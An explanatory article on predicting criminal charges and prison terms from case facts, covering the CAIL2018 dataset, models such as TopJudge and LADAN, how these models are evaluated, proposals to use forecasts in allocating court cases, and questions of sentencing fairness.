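# Predicting criminal charges and prison terms from case facts, and what it means for fairness in court

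## What the task is and why courts might want it

Legal judgment prediction means predicting the outcome of a court case from a written description of its facts. In a criminal case, the model predicts the law article that applies, the charge, and the length of the prison term. The fact description states what the defendant did, and researchers usually extract it from the published judgment. The field is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and much of its work uses Chinese criminal judgments.

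### One theft, three answers

Suppose a man takes an electric scooter worth 4,000 yuan (under 600 US dollars) from outside a shop in a Chinese city. Two days later he walks into a police station, confesses and gives the scooter back. He has no earlier convictions.

The law article is the numbered provision of the criminal code that defines the offence and the range of punishment. Here the article is Article 264 of China's Criminal Law, and the charge is theft. Articles and charges usually correspond, but one article can cover several charges. Article 114, for example, covers arson, causing explosions and several other offences. The charge can also depend on a single detail. If the shopkeeper had come out and the man had punched him to get away, the charge would be robbery, and the minimum sentence would be three years.

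The prison term is less certain. Article 264 has three ranges, which depend mainly on the value of the goods. The scooter falls into the lowest, where the judge may choose anything from a fine to three years in prison. Guidelines from the Supreme People's Court narrow the choice. The judge sets a baseline and then adjusts it by percentages, normally taking off up to 40 per cent for voluntary surrender and up to 30 per cent for returning the goods. If the baseline is ten months, the guidelines allow one judge to grant both reductions in full and arrive at three months, and another to grant 10 per cent for each and arrive at eight.

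The text of the facts nearly determines which article of the law applies and what the charge is, but not the prison term. *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a survey by Feng, Li and Ng (2022), ranks the prison term as the hardest of six prediction tasks, because of the arithmetic as well as the judge's discretion. When a defendant has committed several crimes, the total must be longer than the longest single term but shorter than the sum of them all, and surrendering may reduce it. Errors also carry over from one output to the next, since a model that picks the wrong article starts from the wrong range of terms. Many researchers simplify the problem by dividing prison terms into bands of months and having the model predict only the band.

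Attempts to predict judgments began in the 1950s with American appeals. In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort tried to predict which side would win in the US Supreme Court's "right to counsel" cases, which involved defendants who had stood trial without a lawyer. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that he used 26 factual elements, fitting his method to 14 cases and testing it on another 14. Stuart Nagel applied correlation analysis to case prediction in 1963. These early systems handled noisy data badly and did not generalize to other fields of law. By the 2010s researchers had turned to text classification, in which a program learns from thousands of decided cases which words and short phrases go with which outcome. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues did this in 2016 for the European Court of Human Rights. But a program that only counts words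 treats "stole" and "took" as unrelated. Neural networks learn a numerical representation in which words of similar meaning lie close together. They displaced the older methods from about 2017, helped by large datasets such as CAIL2018, which contains 2.6 million Chinese cases.

### What a court could do with a prediction

The most modest use of a predicted sentence is to check one the judge has already chosen. A judge who has decided on 14 months for the scooter theft could compare that figure with a prediction drawn from past judgments. If the prediction is six months, the judge can write down what is unusual about the case or, if nothing is, may want to reconsider the sentence. The check loses some of its value if the judge sees the prediction first, because the first number a person sees can pull their later judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring.

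A prediction could also help a defendant decide how to plead. Judges in England and Wales can give a Goodyear indication, in which they tell the defendant, before any plea, the maximum sentence that would follow a guilty plea at that stage. The recent Independent Review of the Criminal Courts, led by Brian Leveson, recommended that Crown Court judges do this in every case bound for trial, whether or not the defence asks, unless there is good reason not to. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) reproduces the recommendation. Judges would then have to make many more early estimates, and a model could supply a starting figure or help a defence lawyer judge whether an offer is a good one. But if the model overestimates the sentence after a trial, it adds to the pressure on a defendant, guilty or innocent, to plead guilty.

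A third possible use is drafting. One of the field's tasks that Cui and colleagues list is generating the "court view", the passage in which a judge explains the decision. A clerk could start from a draft that names the article of law and the charge and gives reasons for them. The argument for this is mostly about workload, and Cui and colleagues cite 38 million cases pending in India at the end of 2021. But the reasons in a fluent draft may not describe how a person or program reached the result.

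### When the expected sentence decides the procedure

Courts could also use predictions for allocation, deciding which court hears a case and by what procedure. In some legal systems, this already depends on the sentence the accused would probably get, so someone has to forecast the sentence before anyone has proved the offence.

In England and Wales, theft is a "triable either way" offence, which means either of two courts can try it. Magistrates, most of them volunteers without a law degree, sit without a jury and can impose up to 12 months in prison. The Crown Court has a judge and a jury. At an early hearing, the magistrates consider whether their powers would be enough if the defendant were convicted. If not, they send the case to the Crown Court. A defendant can still insist on a jury trial when the magistrates would keep the case. According to the Criminal Bar Association's *The CBAs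 Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026), this right matters because the defendant can take into account the wider consequences of a conviction, which magistrates cannot do when they first decide whether to keep the case.

In 2026 the government proposed giving the predicted sentence a much larger role in deciding how cases are tried. Under the *Courts and Tribunals Bill* as introduced, a judge sitting alone in a new Bench Division of the Crown Court would have tried either-way cases with a likely custodial sentence of three years or less. The Bill would also have ended the defendant's right to choose the Crown Court and allowed ministers to raise the magistrates' sentencing limit to 18 or 24 months. JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that opposed the plan, noted that it went further than Leveson's proposal, under which two magistrates would have sat with the judge in such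 cases.

MPs disagreed about whether a court could make such a forecast well enough. In Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister described a "high-level assessment" of the kind magistrates make every day, which could take account of mitigating factors such as good character. Two days later, in another sitting recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP called it "far too crude" to make the right to a jury depend on whether an early forecast fell above or below three years. Both arguments have some merit, since magistrates do make such estimates routinely, but a defendant can currently override the result by asking for a jury.

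The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced on 4 October that the government would scrap the three-year plan but keep trial by judge alone for long and technical fraud cases. Eight days later, the Ministry's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) confirmed that ministers would amend the Bill so that almost all Crown Court cases keep their jury. The government still intended to let magistrates impose longer sentences and to end the defendant's choice of court. Together, these changes make the magistrates' forecast matter more than it does today. The House of Commons Justice Committee warned that the loss of flexibility could make the system less fair. The government replied that the existing allocation process is flexible enough, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes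 defeat of juryless trials*. The Bill then went to the House of Lords, where JUSTICE was briefing peers for the report stage in November 2026.

China's expedited procedure depends on a similar guess. Article 222 of the Criminal Procedure Law, added in 2018, lets a basic-level court use it where the likely sentence is three years or less, the facts are clear and the evidence is sufficient. The defendant must also plead guilty, accept punishment and agree to the procedure. The scooter thief would be an obvious candidate. One judge hears the case, and the court generally skips the examination of evidence and the debate between prosecution and defence, though it must still hear the defence's opinion and the defendant's final statement. The court should finish within ten days, or fifteen if the sentence may exceed one year.

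If a model took over these forecasts, the usual error figures would be a poor measure of the harm it did. If it predicted 35 months for a case that would really end in 38, an error of only three months would have denied the accused a jury under the abandoned English plan. A defendant whose case stays with the magistrates because of an underestimate also loses other protections. The Criminal Bar Association mentions the Crown Court's power to dismiss a weak charge before trial and its more robust rules on disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material. The low forecast doesn't cap the sentence either, since magistrates who convict and then find their powers too small can send the defendant to the Crown Court for sentencing. In China, an underestimate could remove most of the hearing. An overestimate mainly causes delay, but the delay can be long. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting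 in the Crown Court in autumn 2026, almost a third of them for a year or longer.

No court in England and Wales or in China is known to use a prediction model to allocate cases. The closest English projects are a listing tool and AI assistants. The listing tool, which a minister described in the UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), is on trial at the Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts and estimates how long cases will take. The AI assistants, described in Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026), are for analysing case material, legal research and finding cases that are ready for trial. Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai and Jiangsu, and judges in Malaysia, do receive predicted sentences, but as an aid to deciding the sentence.

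### Judges who disagree

The best argument for giving judges a prediction is how much their sentences differ without one. This is hard to establish from ordinary court records, because no two cases are alike and a harsher sentence may simply reflect a worse crime. In 1974 the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, avoided this problem by running an experiment on themselves. Fifty judges took part, including all 43 active district judges. Over six weeks, each received up to thirty presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on defendants, and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each case. Twenty of the reports were real, with names and places altered, and represented the circuit's usual cases.

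In the first case in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), the judges' sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. A few outliers don't explain this spread, since twelve of the 45 sentences were for 15 years or more and twelve were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Parole would have reduced the differences somewhat. In the first case, the time before the defendant became eligible for release ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

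Almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so most of the spread in sentences did not come from a handful of harsh or lenient judges. Partridge and Eldridge could find no pattern that explained these shifts, and longer experience on the bench did not reduce the spread. A court therefore cannot fix the problem by monitoring only its toughest judges. It would need a reference point in every case, and a prediction from past judgments is one candidate.

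These defendants were hypothetical, and a busy judge may give a hypothetical file less thought than a real one. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) largely avoids this problem by studying Poland's examination for future judges, where candidates' careers depend on the result. The examination includes a 390-minute sentencing task, and all candidates work from the same court file of more than a hundred pages. Of 232 candidates, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Sitting judges might vary less because they have more experience, although the American results give little reason to think so.

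Sentences in real cases also differ from judge to judge. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, compares judges within the same US federal courthouse, using data up to December 2020. In half of the courthouses, the median difference between judges was 16 months or more, though differences between the cases may explain part of that. The judges' typical sentences matched exactly in only 7 of 159 courthouses.

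Disagreement among judges makes a prediction desirable, but it also limits how accurate the prediction can be. If a model had predicted exactly the median sentence of ten years in the first Second Circuit case, it would still have been wrong by two years or more for at least 24 of the 45 judges. Reading the facts better would not have helped the model avoid these errors, because every judge had read the same facts.

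### Consistent and still unfair

Sentencing consistency means that similar cases receive similar sentences, whichever judge or court decides. It is only one part of what people mean by a fair sentence. Group fairness means that defendants who differ only in a trait such as sex, ethnicity or region receive the same treatment. Due process is the defendant's right to know and contest the case against them, and to have an independent judge decide it and give reasons.

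In an invented example, two defendants have committed the same theft, and one of them is a migrant from another province. Judge A is lenient and Judge B is strict, but both add two months for the migrant. A model trained on their past sentences learns the average for each kind of defendant. If both judges then follow the model, their sentences will match, but the migrant will still get two months more.

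| | Local defendant | Migrant defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, without the model | 4 months | 6 months |
| Judge B, without the model | 8 months | 10 months |
| Either judge, following the model | 6 months | 8 months |

The gap between the judges falls from four months to zero, so consistency is now perfect. The gap between the defendants is still two months. Partridge and Eldridge would find no disparity in the bottom row, because they define disparity as different treatment by *different* judges and explicitly leave out a single judge's prejudices. Some migrants are better off than before, namely those who would have come before Judge B. But a migrant used to have some chance of a lighter sentence than a local man got down the corridor, and now has none. (One thing does improve: with the noise gone, the two months are much easier to see.)

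Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed sentencing in Norway and found that defendants with lower incomes receive substantially longer sentences than wealthier ones, and that men receive longer sentences than women. A model that learns from such judgments has these differences in its training data, even if nobody intended them.

Suppose the model closed the gap and gave both defendants seven months. The result would be consistent and equal between the groups, but it would still fail on due process if neither defendant could find out which facts had produced the number or argue that it rested on a mistake. Feng and colleagues treat explanation as a central problem of the field because defendants have a right to know why a judge decided as he or she did, and a number alone doesn't explain the decision.

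### Predicting the court, not the defendant

Judgment prediction differs from recidivism risk scoring, which estimates whether a person will reoffend. Risk scores typically draw on things like age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, and researchers test them against what the person later does. Judgment predictions draw on the description of the offence, and researchers test them against what the court decided. Because the court's decision is the only standard, a prediction can match it exactly and still repeat an injustice. The best-known American ruling on algorithms in sentencing, the Loomis case in Wisconsin, concerns a risk score, so its reasoning applies only partly to judgment prediction.

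## CAIL2018: 2.6 million Chinese judgments and how well models predict the charge

Researchers usually test models for Chinese criminal cases on court decisions from CAIL2018, a dataset named after the Chinese AI and Law Challenge, a competition held in 2018. Models trained on it can score above 96 per cent on charge prediction, but that figure depends heavily on which cases the dataset contains and how common each charge is.

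### From 5.73 million documents to 2.68 million cases

*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) started from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes judgments from courts across the country. One of the paper's eleven authors, Jianfeng Xu, worked at the Court.

The website holds several types of document, including notices and conciliation statements, and the team kept only judgments. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout. A program using simple search patterns could therefore cut out the fact description as the model's input and take the law articles, the charge and the prison term from the result as the correct answers. No lawyer had to label anything, which is why the dataset could become so large. (Courts write the fact description after reaching the verdict, so it is tidier than anything available at the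 start of a case.)

The team then dropped every case with more than one defendant, because several defendants make prediction much harder. They also dropped charges and law articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, such as insulting the national flag and escaping from prison, and the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which do not belong to particular charges. This left 2,676,075 cases with 183 law articles and 202 charges.

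CAIL2018 leaves out cases in which the court tried more than one defendant together. This excludes most gang robberies and fraud rings, where the court has to decide what each person did and who led the group. The dataset also doesn't use the first 102 articles of China's Criminal Law as labels. These include the general rules on self-defence, attempted crimes, accomplices and voluntary surrender, so a model trained on CAIL2018 never has to predict whether one of those rules applies.

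Acquittals are missing too. Competitors had to predict the charges on which the court convicted the defendant, and "not guilty" isn't among the 202 possible answers. A model trained this way will name an offence whatever the facts are. Cases that prosecutors decide not to bring never produce a judgment. Predicting that decision is a separate task, which *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) studies.

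The filters removed more than half of the original documents. Some of these were notices and other paperwork, and Xiao and colleagues do not give a count for each filter, so the share of defendants missing from the dataset is unknown. Later researchers usually keep only cases with a single charge and a single law article, and raise the minimum number of cases per charge from 30 to 100, which removes offences such as money laundering.

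### How 97.6 per cent accuracy can go with 21.4 per cent recall

Xiao and colleagues trained three standard text classifiers on 1,710,856 of the cases and tested them on the other 965,219. One was a convolutional neural network, which scans the text a few words at a time for phrases that help predict the charge. It predicted charges with 97.6 per cent accuracy and 21.4 per cent macro-averaged recall.

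Recall for a charge is the share of that charge's cases that the model labels correctly. The macro-averaged score is the plain average of these shares over all 202 charges, so a charge with 40 cases counts as much as theft. The ten commonest charges cover 79.0 per cent of the cases. Imagine a model that gets every one of those cases right and every other case wrong. Its accuracy is 79 per cent. Its recall is 100 per cent on ten charges and zero on the remaining 192, so the macro-averaged recall is

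$$\frac{10 \times 100\% + 192 \times 0\%}{202} \approx 5\%.$$

The ten rarest charges cover only 0.12 per cent of the cases, so a model that missed every one of those cases would lose 0.12 percentage points of accuracy but about 5 points of macro-averaged recall. A model would score the network's 21.4 per cent if it recognised 43 charges perfectly and missed the other 159 entirely, though the network's actual errors were surely not divided so neatly.

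An older method in the same test, a support vector machine working from word counts, had a lower accuracy of 94.0 per cent but a higher macro-averaged recall of 56.2 per cent. The neural network got roughly 35,000 more test cases right, although the older method would have been more likely to predict the correct charge for a defendant facing an unusual one.

Recall has a weakness of its own, since a model could get perfect recall on robbery by calling everything robbery. Researchers therefore also measure precision, the share of the cases labelled robbery that really are robbery. They combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single number, the F1 score:

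$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In a hypothetical test of 90 thefts and 10 robberies, a model labels all the thefts correctly but mislabels 6 of the robberies as theft. Its accuracy is 94 per cent. Its F1 score is about 97 per cent for theft and 57 per cent for robbery, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, is 77 per cent. Most later papers report both accuracy and macro-F1.

Teams in the competition soon improved on the early baselines, including the 21.4 per cent. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of CAIL2018*, report that 601 teams took part. The organisers collected 35,922 new cases after the teams had fixed their final models, so no team could have trained on them. On those cases the best charge model reached a macro-F1 of 83.6 per cent, and 96.2 per cent on the version of F1 that pools all cases and so gives more weight to common charges. Teams commonly balanced the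 training data by repeating cases with rare charges or removing some with common ones. Some also made errors on rare charges count for more, and most combined several models.

### Who bears the errors

People whose offence is rare are the most likely to be affected by these errors. This is a problem for a tool meant to help courts, because the model was trained on the fewest examples of the offences that judges also see least. A judge may well want help with a first case of illegally reselling cultural relics, but hardly needs it to recognise theft, which may come up every week.

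Models can also mistake a rarer charge for a common one that resembles it. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem with intentional injury, which models confuse with both intentional homicide and "picking quarrels and provoking troubles". A simple word-counting model predicted intentional injury in most of these cases because that charge was the most frequent.

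Theft and robbery are similar charges, and theft is one of the most common. A model that leans towards theft will sometimes miss a robbery and may then predict a sentence below the three-year minimum for robbery, which helps the defendant and harms the victim of the violence. The opposite mistake counts the same towards accuracy, but it would expose a thief to years in prison that the law does not allow for theft.

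### Looking up the law first

One judgment that Luo and colleagues reproduce shows how close the two offences can be. Early on 6 October 2011, a man was stealing the battery from a farm vehicle when the victim spotted him. He wounded the victim with a knife to avoid capture. The court convicted him of robbery under Article 263, which defines the offence, and Article 269, which turns a theft into robbery when the thief uses violence to resist capture. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan.

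Luo and colleagues reasoned that a model should look up the relevant law before answering, as a judge would. They trained their system on 50,000 judgments covering 50 charges, and masked any charge names that appeared in the facts. The system first runs 321 small classifiers, one for each law article in the data, and keeps the 20 articles that score highest. These 20 included 94 per cent of the articles the courts had cited, while the top five included only 78 per cent.

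A neural network then turns the fact description into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same for each of the 20 articles. The next step, called attention, decides how much each article should count. If $s_j$ is a score for how relevant article $j$ is to these facts, its weight is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{20} \exp(s_k)}.$$

The weights add up to one. For the battery thief, a good model would put most of the weight on Articles 263 and 269 and little on the article for fraud. The network multiplies each article's vector by its weight, adds up the results, joins the sum to the vector for the facts, and calculates a probability for each charge. It predicts every charge whose probability is above 0.4, so it can predict more than one charge.

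Adding the retrieved articles raised the network's macro-F1 only slightly, from 78.9 per cent with the facts alone to 80.5 per cent when training also rewarded it for giving weight to the articles the court had cited. The word-counting model did worse with the retrieved articles because many were irrelevant and it had no attention step to discount them.

When Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct law articles instead, macro-F1 rose to 95.4 per cent. They treat this as an upper bound on what the articles could contribute. The bound is generous because the correct articles largely reveal the charge. A court that cites Articles 263 and 269, for example, has already decided that the theft became a robbery.

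The researchers also tested the system on 100 news reports about crimes, which law students had labelled with charges. The pooled F1 score fell from 90.2 to 79.1 per cent, and the word-counting model's fell from 85.0 to 57.3. Journalists use different words from judges. For example, the everyday Chinese word for "beat up" seldom appears in judgments, because judges use a more formal word for hitting. A system for the public, or for police reports, would have the same problem.

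### Article, then charge, then term

A model that predicts the law article and the charge separately can contradict itself, for instance by choosing Article 264, on theft, together with a charge of robbery. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, designed a system called TopJudge to make this less likely. It follows the order they attribute to judges in countries that decide cases from statutes, who first find the relevant article, then determine the charge, and then set the term. Writing $x$ for the fact description, $a$ for the article, $c$ for the charge and $t$ for the prison term, the probability of a whole judgment factorises as

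$$P(a, c, t \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, a)\; P(t \mid x, a, c).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the facts of the battery thief's case make it 60 per cent likely that Article 263 applies. If it does, the charge is 95 per cent likely to be robbery, and given that article and charge, a term of three to five years is 50 per cent likely. The probability of the whole judgment is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 29 per cent.

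This equation is a general rule of probability and would hold in any order, but the network computes its answers in this order and passes information from one to the next. A system that treats the three answers as independent uses $P(a \mid x)\,P(c \mid x)\,P(t \mid x)$, in which nothing ties the charge to the article. In TopJudge, the charge step receives the facts again along with internal numbers from the article step, rather than a single chosen article. As Feng and colleagues point out, this makes the system less vulnerable to an early mistake but does not guarantee that the answers will be consistent with each other.

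Zhong and colleagues discuss a real case in which a man lit a pile of weeds and the fire spread to a forest. A network without the ordering predicted arson and a term of one to two years, although arson under the article it had chosen carries at least ten years. TopJudge correctly predicted negligently causing a fire, with a term of up to six months.

To see where the benefit came from, the team removed the link from article to charge and retrained the system on judgments from a Peking University database. Accuracy on charges fell only from 95.6 to 94.9 per cent, but macro-F1 fell from 70.9 to 60.2. In that test, knowing the likely article helped mostly with rare charges.

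### Ten questions about every charge

A model may have only ten cases of a rare charge to learn from, but that charge usually shares features with more common ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, used these shared features to help a model learn from few examples. They first trained an ordinary model and looked at which charges it confused. Three master's students in criminal law then defined ten attributes that would distinguish the confused pairs, such as whether the offence involves violence, death, a public place or a purpose of profit. The students marked each attribute as yes, no or not applicable for each of 149 charges. The whole job took less than ten hours.

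For theft and robbery, the attribute that matters is violence. The network learns to predict the attributes and the charge at the same time, and its training penalises mistakes on both:

$$L = L_{\text{charge}} + \alpha L_{\text{attributes}}$$

Each $L$ measures the size of the errors, and $\alpha$ sets how much the attribute errors count (the team used 1). Attributes marked "not applicable" don't count toward the error. For each attribute, the network uses attention to find the relevant words, so for violence it should give the most weight to the words about the knife. It can learn to recognise violence from thousands of robberies and assaults, and apply this to a violent offence it has seen only a few times.

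On the smallest of the three datasets, macro-F1 rose from 32.6 to 49.7 per cent for the 49 rarest charges, but only from 83.3 to 85.2 per cent for the 49 most common. The improvement was larger where the earlier models were weaker. However, each of the rarest charges had ten cases or fewer, so its score depends on very few test cases.

The annotators assigned attribute labels to charges rather than to individual cases, and each case inherited the labels of its charge. If a thief shoved a bystander but the court convicted him only of theft, the training data would record "no violence". The labels therefore reflect the court's legal conclusion, which may differ from what happened.

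### Subtracting what two articles share

Ten hours of annotation doesn't take long, but somebody would have to repeat it for every legal system and after every major reform. In *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to extract the distinctions automatically from the text of the law, using a system called LADAN. One of the team worked at the Supreme People's Court's information technology centre.

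LADAN first measures how similar the wording of every pair of law articles is, giving more weight to unusual words. It links the pairs that are similar enough, and the linked articles form groups. Simply deleting the words that the articles in a group share could make some articles harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues give bribery as an example. If the words shared by the article on officials who take bribes and the one on company employees who take bribes were deleted, and the same were done for the two articles on giving bribes, the remaining text on taking bribes as an official and on bribing an official would be almost identical.

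LADAN does the subtraction on vectors instead. If $v_i$ is the vector for article $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of articles linked to it, the new vector is

$$v_i' = \Phi v_i - \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \Psi[v_i, v_j] + b.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ keeps the useful content of the article, $\Psi$ estimates what it has in common with each neighbour, and $b$ is a constant adjustment. The model learns all three during training. If the articles on theft and robbery are in the same group, the subtraction should weaken the element they share, which is the taking of property, so that the violence and threats in robbery stand out.

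The system then processes the facts twice. The first pass predicts which group of articles the case belongs to. The second gives more weight to words that distinguish the articles within that group, so in the battery case "knife" should now carry more weight than "battery".

Xu and colleagues compared LADAN with the earlier methods on 185,120 test cases from CAIL2018. They adapted some of the methods so that all predicted articles, charges and terms together. The table gives the results for charges as percentages.

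| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to law articles (Luo and colleagues) | 92.76 | 70.74 |
| Plain convolutional network | 95.74 | 81.37 |
| TopJudge (Zhong and colleagues) | 95.78 | 81.33 |
| Legal attributes (Hu and colleagues) | 96.04 | 83.88 |
| LADAN (Xu and colleagues) | 96.45 | 85.35 |

The last four methods differ by less than one point in accuracy and by about four points in macro-F1. The two built to separate easily confused offences did best. TopJudge did no better on charges than the plain network, which predicts the three answers in parallel, so this comparison did not reproduce the large gain from predicting them in order. The amount of training data can't be the whole reason, because the plain network was also slightly ahead on a smaller version of the dataset with about 100,000 training cases.

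These scores also come from easier cases than those in the original dataset. The stricter filters left only 130 of the 202 charges, and each remaining case had exactly one charge and one law article. The battery thief's judgment cites both Article 263 and Article 269. If its labels include both, the filter removes it along with other thefts that became robberies in the same way, which are some of the hardest cases to classify as theft or robbery.

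According to Feng and colleagues, NeurJudge had the best results on CAIL2018 by 2022. It divides the fact description into parts that bear on the charge, such as the knife in a robbery, and parts that bear on the sentence, such as a later confession. Other researchers built systems such as Lawformer by training general-purpose language models on large collections of Chinese legal documents, then adapting them to this task. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) builds on LADAN's method for distinguishing confusable offences and applies it to charges as well as articles.

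A model can also pick the right charge for a poor reason, perhaps because robbery judgments tend to be worded in a certain way. An, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* that a trustworthy model should be sensitive and selective, and should respect the presumption of innocence. One could check the first two by editing the text of the battery thief's case. Removing the knife attack should change the predicted charge from robbery to theft, while changing the make of the vehicle should have no effect. The presumption of innocence is harder to test on CAIL2018 because the dataset has no acquittals for a model to learn from.

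### The best result of 2026

The newest scores are much lower than those in the table, mainly because the test is different. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 test cases from CAIL2018 evenly across the charges, so that theft no longer dominates. Its system, a language model that searches statutes and earlier cases before it answers, reached 79.4 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 71.9. Both were the highest charge scores among the 18 systems and variants tested.

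TopJudge was 71.8 per cent accurate on the same 1,000 cases, 24 points below its score in the table. The two teams trained it separately, but most of the drop probably comes from the mix of charges. The 2026 system would probably also score well above 79.4 per cent on an ordinary mix.

The lead over older methods is modest. Yang and colleagues' system reached 79.4 per cent accuracy, while BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 76.4 per cent after training on the task, a difference of 30 correct answers out of 1,000. Chance could account for part of that difference because there are so few cases for each charge. But Yang and colleagues built their system on a model with only 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so 79.4 per cent is unlikely to be the limit.

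*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also reports state-of-the-art results on CAIL2018. It adds a second test, CJO2025, with later cases than those used for training. Such tests matter because the law has changed since 2018. An amendment in force since March 2021 made throwing objects from a building a separate offence, so a classifier trained only on CAIL2018 cannot predict that charge.

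## A 2019 model that predicts months in prison, and the dispute over publishing it

Zhong and colleagues report that most teams in the 2018 competition predicted the prison term only as a range of months, because simple regression, which fits a formula to predict the exact number, did poorly.

A year later, *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that again predicted prison terms in months. The team, from the Beijing software company Gridsum and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, presented the model at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. It outperformed the models it was compared with, but the paper started a dispute over whether researchers should build such a tool and whether a conference should publish the work.

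### A term for each charge

On 7 July 2017, a man named Cui got into a conflict in a bar. At the police station he refused to cooperate and bit an officer on the arm. The court sentenced him to 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

Earlier models would have predicted only Cui's total sentence. Chen and colleagues, who use his case as their example, wanted to predict a separate term for each charge. This is closer to what the court does, and it shows how much of the total each offence accounts for.

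They collected 238,749 cases from China Judgments Online, the website behind CAIL2018. The cases cover 157 charges and terms from 1 to 240 months, so the model never predicts a life sentence or a death sentence. About 22 per cent of the cases involve more than one charge. For each case, the model receives the prosecutors' accusation, as the judgment reproduces it, and the charges on which the court convicted, so it only has to predict the prison term.

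This is difficult because an accusation can be long and often mixes the details of different offences. The bite matters for the charge of obstructing public affairs, but much less for the charge over the quarrel in the bar. The network therefore has to weigh the details of the same text differently for each charge.

It starts by turning each word into a vector. A layer known as an LSTM then reads the text in both directions and adjusts each word's vector to its context. Next comes the gate, which decides how much of each word to keep for the charge in question:

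$$g_i = \text{sigmoid}(W[\tilde{h}_i; c_j] + b), \qquad h_i = g_i \odot \tilde{h}_i$$

Here $\tilde{h}_i$ is the vector for word $i$, $c_j$ is the vector for charge $j$, and the square brackets join the two. The network learns the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ during training. The sigmoid function turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate value close to 1 leaves an entry almost unchanged, and a value close to 0 nearly removes it.

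Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "bit" is (0.8, −0.5). The gate for obstructing public affairs might be (0.9, 0.7), and multiplying the two element by element gives (0.72, −0.35). The gate for creating disturbances might be (0.1, 0.2), which gives only (0.08, −0.10), so the word hardly affects the prison term predicted for that charge.

The network repeats the reading and gating three times. Adding more rounds made the results worse, probably because the network began to fit its training cases too closely. A convolutional network then picks out the most informative phrases of up to five words, and a final layer converts them into a number of months. The process runs twice for Cui, once for each charge.

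### Adding up the terms

Because the total has to lie between the longest single term and the sum, Chen and colleagues take the midpoint and cap it at 20 years:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{total}} = \min\left(240,\ \frac{\max_j \hat{y}_j + \sum_j \hat{y}_j}{2}\right)$$

If the model predicts both of Cui's terms correctly, the longest is 12 months and the sum is 24, so the predicted total is (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months. With only one charge, the longest term and the sum are the same, so the formula returns that term.

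Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they use the midpoint for convenience. A judge could choose almost any total between 12 and 24 months for Cui, so the formula could be off by nearly six months even if both terms are correct. The possible error is smaller when one crime is much more serious than the other. For example, terms of 120 and 6 months leave a range of only 120 to 126. The cap is also slightly too low for the most serious cases, because the law allows up to 25 years when the separate terms add up to 35 years or more.

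### How close the predictions came

The model predicted the exact number of months for 8.92 per cent of individual charges. It came within 10 per cent of the court's term for 20.66 per cent of them, and within 20 per cent for 42.61 per cent. For a 12-month sentence, a prediction of 10 to 14 months is within 20 per cent.

Total prison terms were a little harder to predict. The model got 8.64 per cent exactly right and came within 20 per cent of the actual total in 40.43 per cent of cases, compared with 35.75 per cent for the best rival. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that predicting charge by charge helps with the total. More than three-quarters of the test cases had only one charge, and so nothing to add up, which weakens this evidence. Their model also received the correct charges along with the case description, while the rival models for totals, as Chen and colleagues describe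 them, received only the description. And since they compared it only with other neural networks, it is unclear how much better it does than looking up the median sentence for each charge.

The team went through 100 examples to find out where the model failed. Some were long and complicated, especially those involving gangs. In others the accusation lacked information that the court had, such as an earlier conviction that called for a heavier sentence. The rest depended on rules that seldom appear in the training data, such as the one that reduces the punishment for someone who injures an attacker by going too far in self-defence.

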